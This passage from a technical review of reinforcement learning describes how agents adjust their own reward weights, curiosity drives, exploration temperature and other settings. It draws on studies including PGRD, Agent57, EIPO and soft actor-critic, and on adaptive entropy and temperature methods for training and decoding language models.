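In the first experiment, the agent can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reaching the worm and eating it can take up to eight steps. Sorg and colleagues looked for the best pair of weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9. The weights made no difference at depth 0, where the agent acts at random, or at depth 8 and above, where it already acts optimally. They helped a great deal at the depths in between. Some agents with a novelty drive did at least as well as agents that planned two steps further but were rewarded only for eating.

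In the second experiment, the agent plans without limit but can't see the worm until it reaches it, and doesn't remember which corridors it has already checked. If it is rewarded only for eating, it gets stuck, because its model of the world predicts food in places where it has eaten before. Over 200,000 steps, it ate about two worms, while an agent that moved at random ate about 1,200. With the best weights, 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty, the agent ate about 14,900. An agent that kept track of the places it had checked ate about 23,000, so the novelty drive made up for much of the missing memory, but not all.

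In a third experiment, the best reward function was nearly the opposite of curiosity. It penalised actions whose results the agent's model had been predicting badly. The grid had a dark room in the middle, with two squares that the agent couldn't tell apart. An agent rewarded only for eating kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. With a weight of −0.963 on prediction errors and 0.267 on eating, the agent took the long way round. The same penalty also worked in a similar world, where a fan blew the agent away from the worm in a way its model couldn't represent.

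| World | Acts at random | Rewarded only for eating | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The figures are worms eaten per 1,000 steps. The reference agent has a memory in the first world, and in the other two it follows the best route that avoids the difficult squares. When Sorg and colleagues used the reward function that was best for the dark room in the world with the fan, the agent still scored 78.2.

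Sorg and colleagues built these worlds themselves and chose novelty and prediction error as candidate drives because they expected both to help. The experiments show that a suitable drive can exist, but not that an agent would easily find one. They also tested Acrobot, a standard problem in which a two-link robot arm has to swing its tip above a line. Rewarding the height of the tip sped up learning at every setting except the one where the agent's estimates were coarsest. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from an altered reward. They don't prove this, but it is consistent with the result at planning depth 8 and with the theorem of Everitt and colleagues that some optimal policy never modifies itself.

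Engineers already had a more cautious way of altering rewards, called potential-based shaping. It adds rewards that speed up learning but provably leave the best policy unchanged. Singh and colleagues point out that adding these rewards is equivalent to starting the agent with different estimates of value, so their influence fades as the agent learns. They don't help the agent that can't see the worm, because under its faulty model the best policy is to stay where it is. To help such an agent, the altered reward has to make a lasting change to which policy it prefers.

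### Adjusting reward weights within one life

Searching through thousands of reward functions takes thousands of lifetimes. An agent with only one lifetime needs to improve its drives as it goes along, and Sorg, Singh and Lewis gave a method for this, policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. Because planning turns reward weights into behaviour, the weights can serve as parameters of the policy, and the agent can tune them by the same methods that other agents use to tune their policies directly.

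At each step, the agent plans a few moves ahead using its current reward weights, and then makes a softmax choice based on the resulting values. It next receives a reward from the outer objective, such as 1 if it has just eaten a worm. If this reward is positive, the agent shifts its weights in the direction that would have made its recent actions more likely:

weights ← weights + α × (objective reward) × (trace)

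Here α is a step size. The trace is a fading sum, over recent steps, of how strongly each weight influenced the probability of the action the agent took. To find this influence, the agent must calculate how the value of each plan would change if a weight changed slightly. This calculation has much the same form as the planning itself.

In the two-action example, the agent's average score by its original standard is 1 + P(task). At the starting weights, the score rises by 0.39 for each unit of task weight and falls by 0.20 for each unit of curiosity weight. An average update with a step size of 1 would therefore change the weights from 1 and 1 to 1.39 and 0.80, and raise the score from 1.73 to 1.88. Later updates would keep moving the weights in the same direction by smaller and smaller amounts, because a noisy agent can always gain a little more by exaggerating the difference between the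 two actions' rewards. In their experiments, Sorg and colleagues kept the weights and rewards between −1 and 1, which prevents endless growth.

The weights provably converge, typically to a local optimum, if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the agent's long-run results in its environment don't depend on where it starts. A local optimum may be far from the best set of weights, so the method can't always replace a wide search.

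The experiments used the worm world again, with movements that sometimes failed. Agents began with the designer's reward for eating and either kept it or adjusted it with PGRD. An agent that planned six steps ahead could always foresee reaching the worm, so it gained nothing from adjustment. Agents that planned fewer steps improved within 5,000 steps of experience. If they could set a separate reward for every action in every situation, they approached the best possible result however far ahead they planned. With a shorter list of drives based on novelty, agents that planned three to five steps ahead approached that result faster, but those that planned fewer than three never came close to it.

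PGRD also compensated for an inaccurate map. When Sorg and colleagues gave agents a model of the grid without its internal walls, the agents took more than ten times as long to learn, but they eventually learned rewards that led them to behave optimally. Looking further ahead slowed learning here because the map was wrong. When the worm was hidden, agents that planned with the designer's reward did worse than those that didn't plan at all, and planning helped only when the reward was adjusted.

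The agent's drives change throughout this process, but they are always judged by the number of worms. The update uses this number directly, and no change to the weights can affect how worms are counted. PGRD therefore avoids the hedonistic agent's mistake, even though it alters its own rewards thousands of times.

### Learning a reward function from scratch

PGRD works for agents that plan with a model. Most well-known game-playing systems since then have learned their policies by trial and error, and *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the idea to agents that learn this way. Its agent contains two neural networks. The first, the policy, learns to maximise the task reward plus λ times an intrinsic reward, so λ is the drive weight. The second produces the intrinsic reward and learns to maximise the task reward alone, by calculating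 how a change in the intrinsic reward would have altered the policy's latest update.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on 15 Atari video games, a common benchmark, with five runs of 50 million steps for each game. The agent with a learned intrinsic reward outscored an otherwise identical agent in all 15, and by more than 10% in nine. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because for each game they tried six values of λ and four of another setting and reported the best result, while the ordinary agent kept its default settings. This also means that a person, not the agent, chose how much the intrinsic reward counted.

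Zheng and colleagues ran a second test on five simulated robot-control tasks, without tuning for each task. They delivered the accumulated task reward only every 20 steps, which made it harder to tell which movements had earned it. Adding a learned intrinsic reward, which arrived at every step, improved performance in four of the tasks and worsened it in the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. They then trained policies on the intrinsic reward alone. This worked about as well as training on both rewards in three tasks, less well in one and better in another. An agent can thus perform a task well without receiving any reward for it, provided that something outside its policy keeps adjusting its intrinsic reward to improve performance on the task.

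*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) returns to learning a reward across many lives. Each life consists of many episodes and begins with a new task and an untrained policy, which learns only from the intrinsic reward. The network that produces this reward carries over from one life to the next and learns to maximise the total task reward over each life. It also receives the history of the life so far, so it can reward the same action differently at different times.

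In one set of lives, the agent has to find a hidden goal that stays in the same place for 200 episodes. Without being programmed to encourage curiosity, the network learned to reward the agent for visiting new places and to stop once the agent had found the goal. Two hand-designed curiosity rewards also encouraged exploration at first, but they kept distracting the agent after it had found the goal.

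In another set of experiments, the agent chooses among three objects. Object A gives a task reward of either 1 or −1, C gives the opposite of A, and B always gives −0.5. The values of A and C swap every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the object that was still best. This made the agent's choices more random, so it adapted to the swap faster than agents that learned from the task reward, which benefited it over its whole life.

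The learned reward function could also train agents unlike those it had developed with, including agents whose left and right, and up and down, were reversed, agents that could also move diagonally, and agents that used a different learning rule. RL², a rival method that transfers a trained policy instead of a reward function, did better when the agent was unchanged, since it could behave well from the first step. But it did poorly when the directions were reversed. Knowledge of what to pursue takes longer to affect behaviour than knowledge of how to act, but it can remain useful after changes to the agent that make the old actions useless.

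A neural network that computes reward from a whole life history is hard to interpret. In *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) instead build the intrinsic reward from a short list of events, such as picking up a weapon or losing a fight, and learn a weight for each. They compute which policy change would most increase the task reward and which would most increase the intrinsic reward, then adjust the weights to reduce the angle between these two directions. They report that agents in five test domains learned faster this way than with earlier methods.

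All the methods that work within a single life use the task reward to find out which way to adjust the drives, so they can't do this until the agent has earned some. Curiosity is most useful before that first reward. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for instance, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points. For such games, researchers have usually designed a curiosity reward by hand and left only its weight to be decided.

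### How much curiosity should count

No single weight on a curiosity reward is right for every game. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared agents with and without a widely used curiosity reward on 61 Atari games. Even with the fixed weight that worked best across the games, the curious agent had a 0.49 probability of outscoring the other (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). Curiosity helped a great deal in *Montezuma's Revenge* but did harm in *James Bond*.

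*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) includes a simple test in which curiosity can do harm. An agent in an otherwise empty room of 15 × 15 squares earns a reward of 1 for stepping on a coin, which also ends the episode. The agent does best by going straight to the coin if curiosity has little weight, but if curiosity has a lot of weight, it does best by avoiding the coin and visiting all the other squares, because taking the coin would end its supply of novelty. It then earns nothing from the task, even though it could have reached the coin.

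#### Agent57: trying out different settings

Agent57, built at the AI company DeepMind, chooses among 32 pairs of settings, each with its own curiosity weight and discount factor. The pairs with high curiosity weights have lower discount factors, because curiosity rewards come often and the agent doesn't need to look far ahead for them. The discount factors go up to 0.9999, at which a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 90% of its weight. An earlier agent, Never Give Up, learned a policy for every pair but spent the same time on each, even if most were useless for the game it was playing.

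Agent57 treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Before each episode, it usually picks the pair with the highest value of

(average game score with this pair in recent episodes) + b/√N

where N is the number of recent episodes in which it used the pair and b is a constant. The second term favours pairs that it has seldom tried. Only recent episodes count, because a pair that suits a beginner may not suit the same agent after a billion frames of practice. Some of the time it picks a pair at random, and during training this happens in half of all episodes.

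The score in this formula is the undiscounted game score without curiosity rewards, so it serves as an outer objective. If the bandit used each pair's total reward instead, it would repeat the hedonistic agent's mistake by favouring pairs whose high curiosity weights or discount factors inflate the total.

Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to score above the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. Never Give Up did so on 51. Agent57 also used separate networks to estimate the value of task and curiosity rewards, and learned from longer sequences of play, so the bandit doesn't account for all of the improvement. But when Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues added a bandit over discount factors alone to another agent, R2D2, the number of games above the human benchmark rose from 52 to 54. MuZero, an agent that plans, had a higher average and median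 score than Agent57, but failed to reach the human benchmark on six games.

The bandit's choices varied from game to game. In *Skiing*, where the only reward comes at the end of the run, it soon settled on a high discount factor. An agent with a fixed discount factor of 0.9999 also beat the human score in *Skiing*, but that setting made its learning unstable when used for all the games. In *Hero*, a high curiosity weight remained best throughout. In *James Bond* and three other games, the bandit began with curious, short-sighted policies and moved towards patient ones that concentrated on the score. This experimenting takes a lot of experience. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human benchmark in *Skiing*.

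#### A constraint on curiosity

Chen and colleagues adjust the weight continuously instead of choosing from a list. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), lets the agent pursue curiosity only on condition that it earns as much task reward as it would without any curiosity. Nobody knows in advance how much that is. The method therefore trains two policies side by side, one on task reward alone and one on the mixture

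(1 + α) × (task reward) + (curiosity reward)

and compares their task rewards:

α ← α − step size × (task reward of the curious policy − task reward of the task-only policy)

Suppose that α is 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and the curious policy earns 8 points while the task-only policy earns 10. Then α rises to 0.7, and the task counts 1.7 times as much as curiosity instead of 1.5 times. If the curious policy had earned 12, α would have fallen to 0.3. Curiosity loses weight whenever it costs task reward, and regains some whenever it leads to more. (To save data, the method estimates the difference from the play of one policy at a time, which is accurate only if the two policies behave similarly.)

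In a small maze where moving dots kept drawing the curious agent away from the goal, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, so curiosity became more important. α levelled off when the agent began to find the goal, and rose after about a million steps. On the 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 0.65 probability of outscoring the agent without curiosity, compared with 0.49 for an agent with a fixed curiosity weight. EIPO had a 0.59 probability of outscoring a version that changed the curiosity weight on a preset schedule. α increased during training in most games but decreased in some. In *Carnival*, the score jumped late in training as curiosity became more important, and a schedule that only lowers curiosity would have missed this gain.

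Chen and colleagues also tuned a fixed curiosity weight separately for each of several games, and EIPO still did better. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from changing the weight over time. On the games where curiosity helps most, however, EIPO's average score was 436, against 427 for a fixed weight with rescaled task rewards, and the uncertainty was far larger than the difference. EIPO therefore helps mainly by preventing curiosity from doing harm where the agent doesn't need it.

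Someone still has to set EIPO's starting value of α and its step size, and the settings that worked for one kind of curiosity reward gave less consistent gains with another. If curiosity draws the agent towards things unrelated to the task, EIPO can only reduce the weight given to curiosity.

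## How agents set the randomness of their choices

A curious agent tries new things because it values them, but an agent whose choices are random enough will also try them by chance. The best temperature, the setting that controls how random the choices are, changes as the agent learns.

### Why an agent may lower its temperature too soon

Suppose an agent knows that action A always gives a reward of 1. It has never tried B, and believes that B either always gives 3 (with probability 0.2) or always gives 0. B's expected reward is 0.6, so A is better for the next step. But if B gives 3, the agent can keep choosing it. With 100 steps left, trying B once and then sticking to the better action gives a total of 139 on average, while always choosing A gives 100. With two steps left, both plans average 2, and on the last step trying B gives 0.4 less on average. Some randomness is therefore useful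 early on, because it can lead the agent to try B, but it has no benefit on the last step.

An agent that judges its temperature by the reward it expects on the next step misses this benefit. By its own estimates, lowering the temperature never reduces that reward, because it shifts choices towards actions with higher estimates. The agent would keep lowering its temperature until it was greedy, and would then learn nothing more about the actions it had stopped choosing.

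Agents with a low fixed temperature learn quickly at first but then become nearly deterministic and get stuck, as Wang and Ni (2020) explain in *Meta-SAC*. Agents with a high fixed temperature choose almost uniformly and make little use of what they have learned. The temperature should also sometimes rise during learning. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with three objects, the learned reward made choices more random shortly before two of the objects swapped values.

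### A target for randomness

Soft actor-critic is a widely used algorithm for controlling robots and simulated bodies. It measures randomness by entropy, the sum of −p × ln(p) over all the actions, where p is an action's probability. With two actions, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when both are equally likely, and 0 when the choice is certain. The agent maximises

reward + α × entropy

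For a single choice, the best policy under this formula is softmax with β = 1/α, so α is a temperature.

In the first version of the algorithm, a person had to find a good α for each task. This is difficult because the right value depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and also changes during training as the agent improves. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, therefore fix the amount of randomness and let α vary. Their agent maximises expected reward on condition that its average entropy is at least a target, H. The rule for α is

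α ← α − step size × (current entropy − H)

If the agent is more random than the target, α falls. If it is less random, α rises.

An agent with a target entropy of 0.5 nats might choose between two actions whose values differ by 1. At α = 1, it picks the better action 73% of the time and its entropy is 0.58 nats, so the controller lowers α. α settles at about 0.72, where the agent picks the better action 80% of the time. If all rewards then double, the gap becomes 2, the agent at first picks the better action 94% of the time, and its entropy drops to 0.22 nats. The controller raises α to 1.44, twice its old value, which cancels the rise in reward sensitivity and returns the agent to 80%.

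It doesn't cancel a change in which action is worth more. In the earlier example, the task is worth 2 and exploring is worth 1. If the agent triples its curiosity weight, exploring becomes worth more than the task, and the agent explores 80% of the time. In this simple case, only the order of the actions has a lasting effect, not the size of the gap between them.

The size of the gap matters again when the agent faces several situations, because the target applies to the average randomness across them. Haarnoja and colleagues chose this so that the agent could be more random where the best action is unclear. Suppose the agent meets two situations equally often, with gaps of 1 and 3. With the same target, α settles at about 1.48, and the agent picks the better action 66% of the time in the first situation and 88% in the second.

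Comparing entropy with a fixed target also avoids the hedonistic agent's mistake. If the agent chose α to maximise its total score, including the entropy bonus, it would keep raising α. For two actions worth 2 and 1, raising α from 1 to 2 would increase the total from 2.31 to 2.95 but lower the average reward from 1.73 to 1.62.

Someone still has to choose the target entropy. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, entropy can be negative, and the usual target is minus the number of action dimensions. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023) applies the algorithm to an underwater vehicle and uses a target of −18 for a policy with 18 outputs. If each output runs from −1 to 1, this is as random as choosing each output uniformly from a band covering about 18% of its range.

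Haarnoja and colleagues found that automatic adjustment using this rule of thumb performed well on all their simulated tasks, including ones where a leading rival method made no progress. With it, a four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours of real-world training. The theory behind the update assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, so the evidence for it comes mainly from experiments.

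### Tuning temperature by its results

Wang and Ni object that the method replaces one setting that needs tuning, α, with another, the target entropy. Their algorithm, Meta-SAC, has no target. It applies the general meta-gradient method, which adjusts a setting according to how it affects the results of learning. At each step, Meta-SAC

1. updates the policy using the current α,
2. estimates how well the updated policy would do from the start of an episode if it always took its central action, without randomness, and
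3. moves α in the direction that would have made this estimate higher.

The estimate in the second step still includes some entropy bonuses for later actions, because leaving them out worked worse. But the method holds the estimator fixed while it adjusts α, so α can improve the score only by changing the policy.

Wang and Ni compared the two methods on four simulated bodies, with five runs each. On the three easier ones, Meta-SAC did about as well as soft actor-critic and slightly worse than a fixed α tuned separately for each task. On the hardest, a humanoid, its final return was 10% higher than any other method's. The target-based α levelled off soon after training began, whereas Meta-SAC's α changed a great deal and ended near zero. One would expect this pattern if randomness helps mainly at the start, but a constant target prevents it. In principle, Meta-SAC could still lower α too soon,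 because it tunes α for the effect of only one policy update, and much of the benefit of exploring comes later.

### Inferring precision

Active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed, treats randomness as something the agent has to infer. The agent gives each plan a score for how well its expected outcomes match the agent's preferences and for how much it would learn. It then chooses by softmax, and the inverse temperature is its "precision", or confidence in the scores. The agent doesn't know the right precision. It starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in, as it does for its beliefs about the world. (Doya has linked inverse temperature in the brain to noradrenaline.)

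In a common version of the model, the revision is

1/precision = 1/(prior precision) − (average score of plans after the evidence − average score before it)

Both averages weight each plan by the agent's estimate of how likely it is to follow that plan. The agent becomes more decisive when new observations support the plans it already preferred. Suppose two plans score 1 and 0 and the prior precision is 1, so the agent gives the better plan a probability of 0.73. If new observations raise this to 0.85, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, and precision rises to about 1.1. The new precision changes the averages slightly, so the agent has to repeat the calculation until the result settles. If equally strong observations favour the worse plan instead, precision falls to about 0.85.

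Soft actor-critic adjusts α to reach a chosen level of randomness, regardless of how well the agent is doing. Precision has no such target and responds to evidence, although its prior still has to be set. If stronger drives double all the scores and no new evidence arrives, precision stays the same, so the agent favours the better plan more strongly. Soft actor-critic would adjust α to cancel this effect.

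### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a softmax over its vocabulary. Developers train models to reason by giving them problems whose answers a program can check, most often in mathematics. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

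This tends to make the model less and less random, which is called entropy collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes it as a feedback loop in which reinforcing successful answers concentrates the probabilities, and the model then produces fewer new successes to reinforce. If a correct approach has a 1% chance of appearing in each answer, a group of eight answers will include it 7.7% of the time. If its chance falls to 0.1%, the group will include it 0.8% of the time, so training will seldom reinforce it.

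Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that for a softmax policy the gradient that drives learning is at most twice the entropy. When the entropy reaches zero, learning stops, even if the model's answers are still poor. Entropy collapse also affects a model's confidence. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that training made a model assign higher probabilities to both its right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them. Deliberately speeding up the collapse made this worse.

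### Why a fixed entropy bonus often fails

Adding an entropy bonus to the reward, as soft actor-critic does, encourages an agent to keep its choices random. In language models, a bonus of constant size has often had little effect. Shen attributes this to the size of the vocabulary. The bonus pushes all tokens towards equal probability, so with 100,000 tokens it almost entirely favours useless ones. In a simulation with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

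The right size for the bonus also depends on how hard the problem is. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, trained a model separately on easy and hard mathematics problems. A larger bonus improved accuracy on the hard problems and reduced it on the easy ones. When they made the bonus much larger, accuracy suddenly dropped on both, and the answers became far longer.

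### Adaptive entropy bonuses

Zhang and colleagues' method, Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER), sets a target of 40% of the model's entropy at the start of training. An overall coefficient rises by a fixed step whenever entropy is below the target and falls by the same step whenever it is above. Each problem then gets a share of this coefficient that depends on its difficulty:

share = (0.2 − fraction of answers correct) / 0.2, or zero if this is negative

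A problem the model solves 10% of the time receives half the full bonus, and one it solves at least 20% of the time receives none.

The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 46.0 |
| Fixed bonus | 48.8 |
| Bonus adjusted to an entropy target | 53.5 |
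| Bonus adjusted to problem difficulty | 53.7 |
| Both adjustments (AER) | 55.4 |

The model trained with AER also solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts (76.0%, compared with 66.0% for GRPO), so it had not gained accuracy by giving up variety. However, Clip-Cov, which prevents collapse by limiting certain updates instead of adding a bonus, scored 55.0% and 75.2% on the same two measures. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from preventing collapse, whichever method is used.

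Shen's method, AEnt, measures entropy only over the more probable tokens, which excludes most of the useless ones. It adjusts the entropy bonus to keep this entropy within a range. Averaged over six benchmarks, AEnt beat GRPO by 1.8 percentage points with one model and 2.8 with another, while an ordinary fixed bonus gained less than one point with either. But adaptive and constant coefficients gave similar accuracy when applied to the same restricted bonus. The adaptive coefficient helped by preventing a late surge in entropy that filled the answers with repetitive reasoning.

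Researchers also disagree about the right target. Zhang and colleagues got their best results at 40% of the starting entropy, and worse ones above 80%. Jin and colleagues held a different model's entropy near its starting level, and its accuracy on a competition mathematics test kept rising after an ordinary GRPO model's had levelled off. Across the benchmarks they used, the correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.89 for programming to 0.63 for following instructions. A single entropy target is therefore unlikely to suit every task.

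Newer methods are more selective. *PAEC* (2026) penalizes low entropy only at the points in an answer most likely to affect later reasoning, and only once entropy there has fallen below its initial level. *STARE* (2026) changes how much particular tokens count in training, and uses a target entropy to determine when to intervene. The problem remains open. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) suggests that entropy collapse may be one of the central challenges in scaling up this kind of training.

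### Models that choose their own sampling temperature

Users or developers can set a trained model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens. Low temperatures usually suit arithmetic and high ones suit fiction, but most systems apply one temperature to everything. In *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 a small added network that uses the model's internal activity to choose among six temperatures from 0 to 1. Without changing the rest of the model, they had it answer each prompt several times at different temperatures, scored the answers, and trained the network to choose the temperature that produced the best answer over the one that produced the worst.

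The network learned to set low temperatures for mathematics and high ones for stories. It set the temperature to 0 for a question about the capital of Guinea-Bissau and to 1 for a story about a bitter rivalry. A second version could change the temperature at every token. When every sentence of a story had to begin with "Ab", its temperature averaged 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 for the rest.

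The gains in quality were modest. On general instructions, a scoring model rated the adaptive answers higher than those at each fixed temperature in 51% to 55% of comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the version that chose one temperature per answer scored 81.6%, the same as a fixed temperature of 0.

AutoDeco, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) present in *The End of Manual Decoding*, sets the temperature and top-p at every token. Top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The researchers trained AutoDeco on mathematics solutions, adjusting both settings to make each correct next token more probable rather than comparing whole answers. When the model's first choice is already correct, the best temperature is close to 0. These tokens were common enough to make the predicted temperature too low everywhere, so the researchers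 left out a large share of them, for example 60%, during training.

The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 46.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6 | 34.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 52.3 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5 | 56.6 | 58.1 |

AutoDeco also helped with programming, general knowledge and following instructions, although it was trained only on mathematics. It came within one point of the best fixed settings for each benchmark, which the researchers found by searching on the test questions. Its main benefit is that developers don't have to search for these settings. The best fixed temperature for Llama-Nemotron-8B was 0.8 on one mathematics test and 0.3 on a set of science questions, and a developer can't know in advance which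 kind of question a user will ask.

AutoDeco's predicted temperature sometimes rose when a prompt asked for more innovative and diverse answers, and sometimes fell when a prompt asked for certainty. This effect was unreliable until the researchers trained for it directly. After that, a request for low diversity reduced the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61, with a decrease on 99 of 100 test questions. A request for high diversity raised the average to 0.82, with an increase on 96 of the 100. The control was still imprecise, because a request for no randomness at all lowered the temperature only modestly, when it should have fallen almost to 0.

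Kong and Lin (2026), in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, set the temperature from the social setting a prompt implies. Their system places the prompt between types such as "rigorous" (temperature 0.3) and "playful" (1.5). It won 30.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, while the best fixed temperature won 25.7%. On GSM8K, however, it did significantly worse than a temperature of 0. Kong and Lin chose each type's temperature by hand, so the system could not learn from such failures. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) describes a decoder that instead sets its temperature using a learned estimate of how likely the answer is to succeed from that point.

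### Learning the temperature during training

During training, the temperature also affects which answers the model gets to learn from. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TAMPO for adjusting it. TAMPO uses the temperature at which the model would be most likely to produce each answer, which is high for an answer full of improbable tokens. It shifts towards higher temperatures if the successful answers in a batch are mostly of this kind, and away from them if the failed answers are. Dang, Lan and colleagues could not use Meta-SAC's approach because training systems usually generate answers in a separate step that gradients can't pass through.

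TAMPO can therefore raise the temperature even though it relies on immediate results. Unlike the agent at the start of this section, which relied on its own estimates, TAMPO uses the actual scores of answers, and these can show that the model's most probable answer is wrong. But the model has to produce a correct answer at least occasionally before TAMPO can adjust the temperature in response.

*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to set its own temperature at each token during training. A small added network first decides whether to change the temperature and, if so, then picks the new value. The network and the model learn from the same reward, which is based on whether the final answer is correct. The network learned to use high temperatures in uncertain stretches of reasoning and low ones for calculations and final answers.

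With a 4-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 40.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for the best fixed temperature and 38.8% for TAMPO. With a smaller model, the figures were 30.5%, 29.4% and 28.3%. Dang and colleagues had reported that TAMPO beat fixed temperatures, so TAMPO's advantage may depend on the set-up. Zhou and colleagues tried fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, and 1.2 worked best with both models, so a higher one might have narrowed the gap with this method.

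## How agents learn their own settings from results

A target for randomness controls one setting, but an agent can also learn its settings in general by trial and error. An inner loop learns how to behave under the current settings, and an outer loop changes the settings according to the results. Agent57's bandit and the methods that learn an intrinsic reward are outer loops for particular drives. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides outer loops into those that learn from many tasks and those that run alongside ordinary learning on a single task. An agent that adjusts its drives during its lifetime usually needs the single-task kind.

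### Keeping random changes that coincide with improvement

Schweighofer and Doya's *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm that tunes the learning rate, the inverse temperature β and the discount factor γ together. Engineers often schedule such settings by hand, for instance by raising β steadily over time, but a fixed schedule can't respond when the environment changes.

1. Add a small random perturbation to each setting.
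2. Keep a medium-term and a long-term running average of reward.
3. If the medium-term average is higher, rewards have recently improved, so move each setting in the direction of its perturbation. If it is lower, move each setting the other way.

In symbols, with time constants τ₁ and τ₂ and a step size μ:

medium ← medium + (reward − medium)/τ₁

long ← long + (medium − long)/τ₂

setting ← setting + μ × (medium − long) × perturbation

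Suppose β is 1 and its current perturbation is +0.2. If the medium-term average is 1.80, the long-term average is 1.73 and μ is 1, β rises by 0.07 × 0.2 = 0.014. Had the perturbation been −0.2, β would have fallen by the same amount.

A single update is weak evidence that a change to a setting helped, because rewards may have risen by luck or because the agent has learned something. But the perturbations are random, so gains unrelated to a setting push it up about as often as down. Over time, a setting moves steadily only if its perturbations affect reward. The agent can therefore tune all three settings from the same two averages without knowing what any of them does, but it needs many perturbations to tell a real effect from luck.

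Schweighofer and Doya tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent saw one of four pictures at each step and pressed one of two buttons. Its choice determined the immediate gain or loss and the next picture, and it sometimes had to accept a worse immediate result to reach a better one later. A low γ hurts performance in such a task. For example, losing 1 now to gain 3 two steps later is worthwhile only if 3γ² is greater than 1, which requires a γ above 0.58. The other was a non-linear control task, in which effects are not proportional to actions. They report that the algorithm robustly found suitable settings and controlled them over time in both stable and changing environments.

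The algorithm has its own settings, namely two time constants and, for each setting it tunes, a step size and two numbers that govern the perturbations. Schweighofer and Doya ask whether tuning these would require "meta-meta-learning algorithms", and so on without end. This regress matters little if rough values at the top level work for many tasks, because nobody then has to retune them for each one.

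*Active exploration in parameterized reinforcement learning* (Khamassi and Tzafestas, 2016) tested a version without random perturbations. It sets β directly from the difference between the two averages, so that the agent explores more whenever rewards drop. A simulated robot had to hold a person's attention by choosing one of six actions and how to perform it. The best choice changed every 1,000 steps. Attention never rose much above 6 out of 10 with fixed settings, but with adjustment it fell only briefly after each change and then returned to 10. This version is less general than the original because its designers decided in advance which way β should move.

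An outer loop can slow an agent's learning as well as speed it up. *Reinforcement learning establishes a minimal metacognitive process* uses a similar perturbation rule to model how people adjust the speed of their motor learning. If an experimenter pays more for learning less, the rule lowers the learning rate.

### Calculating the effect of a setting

With random perturbation, an agent measures the effect of a setting by trying it out. If the learning rule is a smooth formula, the agent can calculate the effect instead. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to do this for the discount factor and other settings that define the return.

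Let θ stand for the numbers that determine the agent's behaviour and η for a setting. The inner loop uses some experience to update θ:

θ′ = θ + f(experience, θ, η)

The agent then acts with θ′, and the outer loop scores the new experience with a function J′, which uses fixed reference settings η′. To find out how η affected the score, apply the chain rule:

dJ′/dη = (dJ′/dθ′) × (dθ′/dη)

The old θ was already in place before this update, so for a single update η can affect θ′ only through f. The last factor is therefore the derivative of f with respect to η, and the outer loop changes the setting by

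η ← η + step size × (dJ′/dθ′) × (∂f/∂η)

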